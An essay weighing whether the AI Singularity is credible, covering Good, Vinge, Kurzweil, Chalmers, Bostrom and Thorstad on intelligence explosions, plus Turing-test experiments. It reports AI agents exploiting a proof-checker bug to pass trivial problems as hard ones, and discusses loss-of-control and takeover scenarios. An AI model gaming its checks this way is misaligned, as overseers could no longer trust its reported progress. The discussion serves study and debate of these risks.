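# The AI Singularity: credible concern or alarmism?

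## What does the Singularity scenario claim?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress moves beyond human understanding and control. In the version most debated today, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can do the work of the people who build AI, they produce better systems, which produce better ones still, until they far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject call this process an intelligence explosion and the resulting system a superintelligence. Some of them expect it to bring great wealth and very long lives, while others expect humans to lose control of the world or go extinct. Many people doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen at all.

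### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The modern form of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would then be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not raising an alarm.

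Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, raised the alarm in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would soon have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four ways this intelligence could arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be rapid. Animals adapt hardly any faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would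 be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals.

Vinge was much gloomier than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins, and he listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s had perhaps one ten-billionth of a brain's computing power. Engineers would then find that they could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware would stop improving, and nothing would ever "wake up".

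Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines the Singularity as a period of change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicts it by extrapolating exponential growth, which can be hard to notice for a long time. Lily pads that cover less than one per cent of a lake, for example, need only seven more doublings to cover all of it. He holds that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, and calculates that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That figure holds only if the doubling continues for a hundred years.

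Kurzweil's scenario is distinctive in that people merge with machines. He expects billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to connect neurons with machine intelligence. The machine part of each mind would keep growing while the biological part stayed fixed, so the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking. He still holds this view. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of his sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as expecting that "the AIs will become part of us".

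### Three senses of one word

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows beyond any limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to human history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who quotes the remark, thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw a mind greater than a human one as the essential feature of the Singularity.

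So the word had at least two meanings before it became popular, and it soon had more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted them into three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which studies those dangers. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

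The event-horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind from anything in the past. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind requires being equally smart, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing as well as it does. This seems to go too far, since a weaker player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat him.

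Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that smarter machines will not speed up the trend. He was annoyed by writers who mixed the three together, and more annoyed by readers who ignored all three and dismissed the subject as "geek religion".

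People still conflate different versions of the Singularity. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the singularity, but he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description fits accelerating change much better than an intelligence explosion.

From here on, "the Singularity" without further qualification means one brought about by an intelligence explosion. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones.

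### The systems in question

Good and Vinge wrote about machines that did not exist, whereas the current debate is about a particular kind of existing program. A few terms come up often in that debate.

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It gains its abilities through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to bring the model's output closer to what the developers want. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a means of running code, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Compute is the hardware and running time needed to train and operate a model. Researchers also need it for experiments, so a shortage can hold back research even where talent is plentiful. A benchmark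 is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the system can do work that resembles them only loosely.

In these terms, Good's loop would consist of agents that write the training code, choose the data and run the experiments for the next model, which would then take over this research and do it better.

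### Five claims

The Singularity scenario consists of at least five claims, though people often argue about it as if it were one. Each could be true while another is false.

1. AI systems come to do AI research as well as people do.
2. Their work feeds back into better AI systems.
3. Progress then accelerates, and goes a long way before it stops.
4. Humans lose control of the result.
5. All of this could happen soon.

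The claim about research ability covers more than writing code. AI research also involves choosing questions worth asking and noticing when a result is wrong. If a system were superb at coding but poor at these other tasks, the pace of research would still depend on people.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each round takes only as long as training a new model, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories. Zhang and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, call self-improvement weak when a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and strong when it gets better at improving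 itself, which Good's argument requires.

Even strong feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because the gains may shrink with each round. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the last. Even if the rounds continued forever, the system would end up only a little over a fifth better than it began. An explosion requires gains that hold steady or grow from round to round for long enough that machines leave people far behind. A burst that doubled the pace of research for a year and then faded would be important, but it would not be a Singularity.

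Loss of control is a separate matter, and the worry is older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage "take control". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) was certain that the explosion would happen but undecided about what would follow. He thought it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people. Control could also be lost without an explosion, if people handed over one decision after another to machines only moderately better than themselves and then found that they could not take the decisions back.

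Kurzweil accepts the first three claims in full but rejects the fourth. In the chapter at the Kurzweil Library, he expects machines to match human engineers, gain access to their own designs and improve them in an accelerating cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow", until machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He does not conclude that humans lose, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological" and that civilisation will stay human too.

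Kurzweil's answer depends on counting the machines as people, which does little for anyone who would rather remain as they are. He partly concedes this, admitting that the chance to merge with machines does not necessarily calm those who want to stay "unenhanced". He assures them that superhuman intelligences will appear to be their devoted servants, which will take only a trivial part of the intelligences' attention, though Vinge would have questioned what would keep them devoted.

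The timing of the Singularity is independent of the claims above. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil chose 2045 for the Singularity, but a person could accept their reasoning and still expect the event to be three centuries away. The date determines how urgent the matter is and who will have to deal with it.

### When is a concern credible, and a warning alarmist?

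A concern can be credible even if people warn about it in an alarmist way.

A concern is credible if each step has some support in argument or evidence, and if the probability of all the steps together is not negligible given what is at stake. As an illustration, someone who gives each of the five claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the complete scenario about 17 per cent. At 30 per cent each, the figure falls to roughly one in 400. An engineer would still close a busy bridge that had a one in 400 chance of collapse. People could also lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion, so a low probability for the complete scenario does not show that the danger from AI is equally low.

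A warning is alarmist if it claims more than the evidence supports or urges a response out of proportion to the danger. Two people who have read the same evidence can share a concern without both being alarmists. One might say there is a few per cent chance of catastrophe and ask for outside inspection of AI laboratories. The alarmist would say catastrophe is certain and tell students to abandon their degrees.

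Credible concern and alarmism can appear in the same essay. In his abstract, Vinge states flatly that the means to create superhuman intelligence will arrive within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. A few pages later he writes, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", and gives reasons. The concern he raises in the longer discussion deserves an answer, but his abstract claims more than that discussion supports.

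## Does it follow that machines able to improve machines would leave people behind?

Good inferred that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work, including machine design, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds a step that Good left unstated. A machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first such machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to every later one.

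This argument proves less than Good claimed. It shows that each machine can be better than the last, but not how much better. If each gain is half the last, as in the earlier example, the total improvement will always be less than twice the first gain. Greater skill doesn't always produce better results either. A careful ten-year-old can always hold a chess grandmaster to a draw at noughts and crosses, because the game is simple enough for the child to play perfectly. If machine design had a ceiling slightly above the human level, Good's machines would soon reach it and stop improving.

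Good also compared his machine with one person at a time. Thousands of specialists design a modern computer chip or a large language model, using tools and results from many thousands more, so a machine could be cleverer than each of them and still be a worse designer than all of them together. Even a machine that could design a better successor might never do so.

### The argument in numbered steps

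Chalmers rewrote the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
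2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence is coming. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on a precise date. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which allows for outside events that would stop the process.

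Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a physical machine, and people can in principle simulate any physical machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. An opponent could reply that the mind depends on something non-physical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers mentions both replies but sees little evidence for the strong form of dualism that the first requires. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

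The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

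The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Suppose that people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers then needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That machine can then design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such generations would be enough. It would take seven if intelligence doubled each time and 463 if it rose by 1 per cent. Any constant percentage gain would eventually reach that level. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine over enough generations.

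Chalmers argues that there will be superintelligence unless a defeater prevents it. To keep that claim from being trivial, he counts as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have. A nuclear war could do that, and so could a shortage of energy or money. People might also lose interest in building AI+ or ban it, and the machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests. He considers failures of motivation the most likely defeaters.

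If returns diminished, so that each generation of machines brought a smaller gain than the last, the proportionality thesis would be false and Chalmers's argument for the third premise would fail. A government ban on the research would be a different sort of obstacle, because Chalmers could still be right about what the machines were able to do.

### Why expect the gains to keep up?

Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thinks a 10 per cent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. For example, he takes Alan Turing's design ability to have been only a little greater than an average person's, yet enough to produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance".

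Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it isn't evidence about returns after dozens of rounds of improvement. It also equates intelligence with the ability to design machines, though many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design a computer. Thorstad adds that Turing's lead as a designer may not have been small, given what he designed. These criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support, although they don't show that it is false.

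Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, takes a different approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Thorstad's summary, he treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of intelligence takes. Once a machine does its own design work, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though the growth rate might be low. If recalcitrance rises faster than the machine improves, progress slows.

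Neither case produces the sudden takeoff that Bostrom expects. To get one, he assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a machine more intelligent, halves each time the machine's intelligence doubles. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom supports this assumption with the history of computing. If computers doubled in capability every eighteen months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant, the same effort must have been producing larger and larger gains. Thorstad rejects both premises. Chip companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. As for capability, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Without those premises,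 the same history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

Some of Bostrom's other reasons are plausible but give his conclusion little support. He suggests that a machine could improve quickly by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. That could happen, but Thorstad points out that Bostrom gives no evidence that it will.

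Thorstad also argues directly against the claim that intelligence will accelerate until machines stand to people as people stand to mice. He considers the claim extraordinary, so he wants extraordinary evidence for it. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. Anglers catch the foolish fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. He says a better angler wouldn't solve this, because the problem is with the pond. Physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms also hinder progress, as do bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process will never run more than ten times faster.

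The usual answer to the argument that ideas get harder to find is to add more researchers. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that training a human researcher takes years. A company with an artificial researcher could start twenty times as many copies of it within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The number of researchers could then grow faster than ideas get harder to find, but whether it would is an empirical question. They also concede that extra copies help only with the thinking, and that somebody still has to run the experiments.

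The bottleneck argument is correct, but a process that runs ten times faster would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Thorstad argues against the idea that growth will keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge. Even that short advance might be enough to put machines well ahead of people.

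The economist Bryan Caplan overlooked this in a post at Econlib (2013). He argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off, so the gains from self-improvement should shrink. One of his readers replied that a process can level off far above us. Caplan also observed that clever people, even those who spend their lives studying intelligence, do not seem to get any cleverer. The same reader answered that people have no good way to rewrite their own brains, whereas a machine with access to its own code could rewrite itself. Both replies seem right, though the machine would still have to know what to change.

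### Speed and experiments

Chalmers argues that machines could still become much faster if their gains in intelligence shrink. He quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work, and machines with human-level intelligence take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings after four years. The laws of physics would prevent infinite speed, but they might allow a very large increase first. Chalmers thinks that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

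The argument is weak because thinking is only part of the work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which agents make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but a test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to find everything when tests were quick, and 902 units when they were a hundred times slower. Luuk also shows that this agent can never be more than ten times as fast as one that chooses the best hypothesis a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses.

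He partly builds these results into the model. His agents can't invent a quicker test or design one experiment that settles five questions at once, as good scientists often do. He also accepts that the limits are much weaker where all the work is digital. Most AI experiments run on computers, so his argument is stronger against sudden breakthroughs in biotechnology than against rapid progress in AI software. Chip production involves long delays and falls somewhere in between.

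### Does intelligence grow inside one mind?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet made the more basic objection that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment, so a mind can't rapidly become far more intelligent in isolation by redesigning itself. If he is right, a machine that doubled the power of its "brain" while everything else stayed the same might be little better at solving real problems.

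This view has considerable merit. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to hunt or farm for his food, even with all the right books. He relied on other people's labour as well as their ideas. They also imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to relativity.

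One reply is to make the argument without the word "intelligence". Chalmers knew that many people doubt the word names a single quantity, so he gave a second version of his argument. It applies to any ability, such as programming, if people can create systems that have more of it than they do, and if systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. If the first system has 1.2 times the human level, the next can have at least 1.2 times that, and the ability grows explosively as the process repeats.

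This avoids the problem of definition, but it limits what the argument shows. An explosion in programming ability matters to most people only if other abilities improve with it, and Chalmers admits that they might not. Machines could become extraordinarily good at writing programs and remain mediocre at medicine or at making peace. He calls the question open, though he suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the explosion interesting, partly because a superb designer of systems could build one that was good at medicine.

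A more direct reply to Chollet is that AI systems aren't isolated. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, search the web, run code and work alongside copies of themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways such systems could improve later ones. They can write better code and designs for their successors. They can leave behind proofs, tools and notes, as people leave textbooks, so that later systems don't have to repeat the work. They can also divide the labour among specialised systems. So even if Chollet's premise is true, machines could still improve one another through something like a culture of their own.

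Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also regard intelligence as social, but they think an explosion is under way. In their view, each earlier explosion created a new kind of group and left individual brains much as they were. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing made institutions possible. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the current explosion to follow the same pattern and grow "like a city", with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together. They call the usual picture of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong".

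Some of their evidence comes from their earlier study of reasoning models, which are AI models that write out a chain of steps before they answer. The models often produced a sort of internal debate, in which different points of view questioned and corrected one another, even though training had rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers deliberately encouraged this debate, the models did better on hard problems.

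This attractive picture gives little reassurance that people wouldn't be left behind. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in this new society to be non-biological. They write that humans "remain in the loop", which is partly a forecast and partly a hope, and they offer no argument that people's contributions would stay important once agents could make the same contributions faster. Their experiment even weakens the objection from isolation, because a model that can hold its own debate depends less on outside partners. They do undermine the idea that the danger must come from a single machine, and they worry that governments will make policies against a technology that may never exist.

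The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar view years earlier, in a long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that improvement comes from many small contributions spread across an economy, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Econlib summarizes his position as superintelligence arriving gradually and in many places, without a sudden "foom". Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, and Luuk quotes him as writing in 2008 that, past a critical point, self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

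Hanson says technology advances mostly through many small improvements, and the recent history of AI supports him on this point. Developers now need far less computing power to reach a given level of performance than they did ten years ago, and Genewein and colleagues attribute this mostly to many small changes, with only a few big breakthroughs among them. But small contributions need not come from many independent people and companies. If a single company ran a million artificial researchers, each could make a tiny improvement and the company would own every improvement. Hanson's case is strongest while the contributors are separate people who change jobs and publish their results.

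Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky but still accepted that superintelligence was plausible, which surprised Caplan, who otherwise sided with Hanson. If machines overtook people slowly and in many places at once, people would have more time to react and no single machine would rule the world, but people would still be left behind.

### Is there room above the human level?

None of this matters if human intelligence is close to the maximum. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit, and Genewein and colleagues give a more detailed argument. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches a typical human at most mental tasks, and they think AI is unlikely to stop near that level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones. A digital system can run faster on better hardware, take in several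 books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Its owner can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what each of them learns, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can't be duplicated. All of these advantages grow as computers improve.

By their high standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. This deals with the gap in Good's argument between outperforming one clever person and outperforming a whole industry, because a machine that met this standard would be a better designer than the industry too.

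The report also draws on a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who helped write the report, proposed measuring an agent by its average success over every task that a computer could in principle describe, with simpler tasks counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by weighing every computable explanation of what it has seen. No computer could run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power. Intelligence in this sense is therefore a continuous scale with plenty of room for improvement. But the simplest approximations need vastly more computing power for each small improvement, so the theory shows that higher intelligence is possible without showing that anyone could supply the computing power to reach it.

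Even a superintelligence couldn't send signals faster than light, play provably perfect chess or speed up a chemical reaction by thought alone. But it is hard to draw practical conclusions from these limits. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because good approximations are enough. Genewein and colleagues say that no one can tell today whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

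They also take seriously one reason why AI might stop near the human level. Today's models learn mostly from what people have written, and may be limited to the concepts people already have. The report calls this the abstraction barrier. It would explain why models pass human exams so quickly without implying that they will surpass human reasoning just as quickly. To form really new concepts, they might have to learn from the physical world and test their ideas against it, at the pace of laboratory science. This is the best available answer to Chalmers's second premise, because it explains why the ceiling would be near the human level, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

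Even if each system's ability had a ceiling, the paper argues, large numbers could make up for it. Millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, might together count as superintelligent even if none was a genius. That depends on the task. Many research problems can be divided among people working at the same time, but a thousand average mathematicians couldn't necessarily do the work of one Gauss.

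### The third premise carries the weight

Thorstad, as sceptical as anyone here, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. The case that they could go somewhat beyond it is also fairly good, since machines can be copied and sped up. Chalmers's argument therefore depends mainly on its third premise, and in particular on the proportionality thesis. It requires the gains to hold up for long enough, which could mean seven generations or several hundred, and neither he nor Bostrom gives a good reason to expect that. The objections make it likely that the gains will shrink at some point, but they don't establish whether that point is just above the human level or far beyond it.

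The thesis also assumes, though Good never mentioned it, that a machine designing its successor can tell whether the successor is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and count it among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop it. A self-improving system with a faulty test of progress could similarly go through many generations and get better only at passing the test.

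How quickly people fall behind depends mostly on the third premise, but they may fall behind under much weaker assumptions. Suppose every machine stopped improving at the level of a good human engineer, and running one cost a few pence an hour. The owners could run millions of them day and night, and human engineers would have trouble competing for most of the work. This would involve no explosion in Good's sense, and it could happen even if the proportionality thesis were completely false.

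## Has any machine passed the Turing test, and does it matter?

For decades, sceptics answered the idea that machines would soon surpass people by pointing out that no machine could yet pass for a person in conversation. A chatbot that could not follow a conversation past three sentences did not seem close to redesigning itself into a superintelligence. Machines can now pass for people, at least in typed conversations of a few minutes. But even when they could not, their failure was weaker evidence than it seemed that superintelligence was far off.

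### The argument from bad chatbots

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) called true AI "utterly implausible". His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and removed 16 hours later, after it had picked up Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler from other users. He thought Tay fairly represented the state of AI. He wanted people to stop worrying about science fiction and use the technology against famine, poverty and environmental disasters. In a later version, written after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, he also cited the Turing test and the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Nobody won the contest's silver medal, which was for fooling half the judges.

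Oxford University Press (2018) published a plainer statement of the inference on its blog. In 1952, Turing said a computer would take "at least 100 years" to pass his test. The writer thought progress since then gave no reason to doubt that estimate, and concluded that the time to plan for dystopia or utopia was far off.

This was a sensible argument in its day. Ordinary conversation draws on much of what people know, so a program that couldn't follow a conversation was unlikely to follow a research paper. But sceptics who made the argument committed themselves to a test that machines might one day pass.

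### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. On the usual reading, the machine pretends to be human and competes against a real person. It does well if the interrogator guesses wrong as often as in the original game.

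Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Many people have since taken this as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well models can imitate particular people, treats it as a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing's later remarks support that reading. He said in 1952 that the test was at least a century away, so he is unlikely to have thought that his forecast for 2000 amounted to passing it.

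In 2014, at an event to mark sixty years since Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by fooling a third of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for the criterion, and point out that the chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its poor English and its ignorance. Kurzweil wasn't impressed either, although he had bet that a machine would pass by 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript to show how bad the program was, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

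### The San Diego experiments

Large language models revived interest in the question. In an online game, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model, and they recognised the models only 60 per cent of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, reported a more careful experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Each participant spent five minutes chatting with a single partner. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for actual humans and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

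A judge who talks to only one partner has nobody to compare the machine with, and a trusting judge can call everyone human. Turing's three-player game removes both problems. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator typed to a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was human. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical game had about eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

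They gave the models two kinds of instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some recent news and details of the experiment. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

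| System | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators it was human more often than the real people it played against did. Meta's LLaMa was about as convincing as the people it played against. The interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in more than three-quarters of games, so they weren't simply guessing.

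A machine can seem more human than a human because interrogators compare both witnesses with their own idea of how people and machines talk. Many of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen admit that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

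The table also shows that the Goostman result meant little. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled 27 per cent of the online participants, close to the 30 per cent that the organisers treated as a historic success in 2014.

An obvious objection is that the researchers told the models how to win. Jones and Bergen reply that all programs need instructions, and that a language model without any would fail by admitting to being an AI. Their reply is fair, but the large gap in results between the two prompts shows that people supplied part of the skill. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so.

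### Longer games and harder judges

Five minutes isn't long, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators picked as the human in 59 per cent of games. LLaMa managed 56 per cent and ELIZA 17. Again, both modern models passed. LLaMa had fooled 65 per cent of the online participants in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance.

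In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), two researchers in Finland, expected a model to fail the test in Finnish because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They set no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. To address the complaint about prompts, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write its own instructions. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed by the researchers' own criterion.

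The judges often made the mistake of trusting colloquial language. In 23 rounds they gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking an answer came from a human, and they were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on what people believe machines can do. If that is right, passing may become harder as judges learn which signs to ignore.

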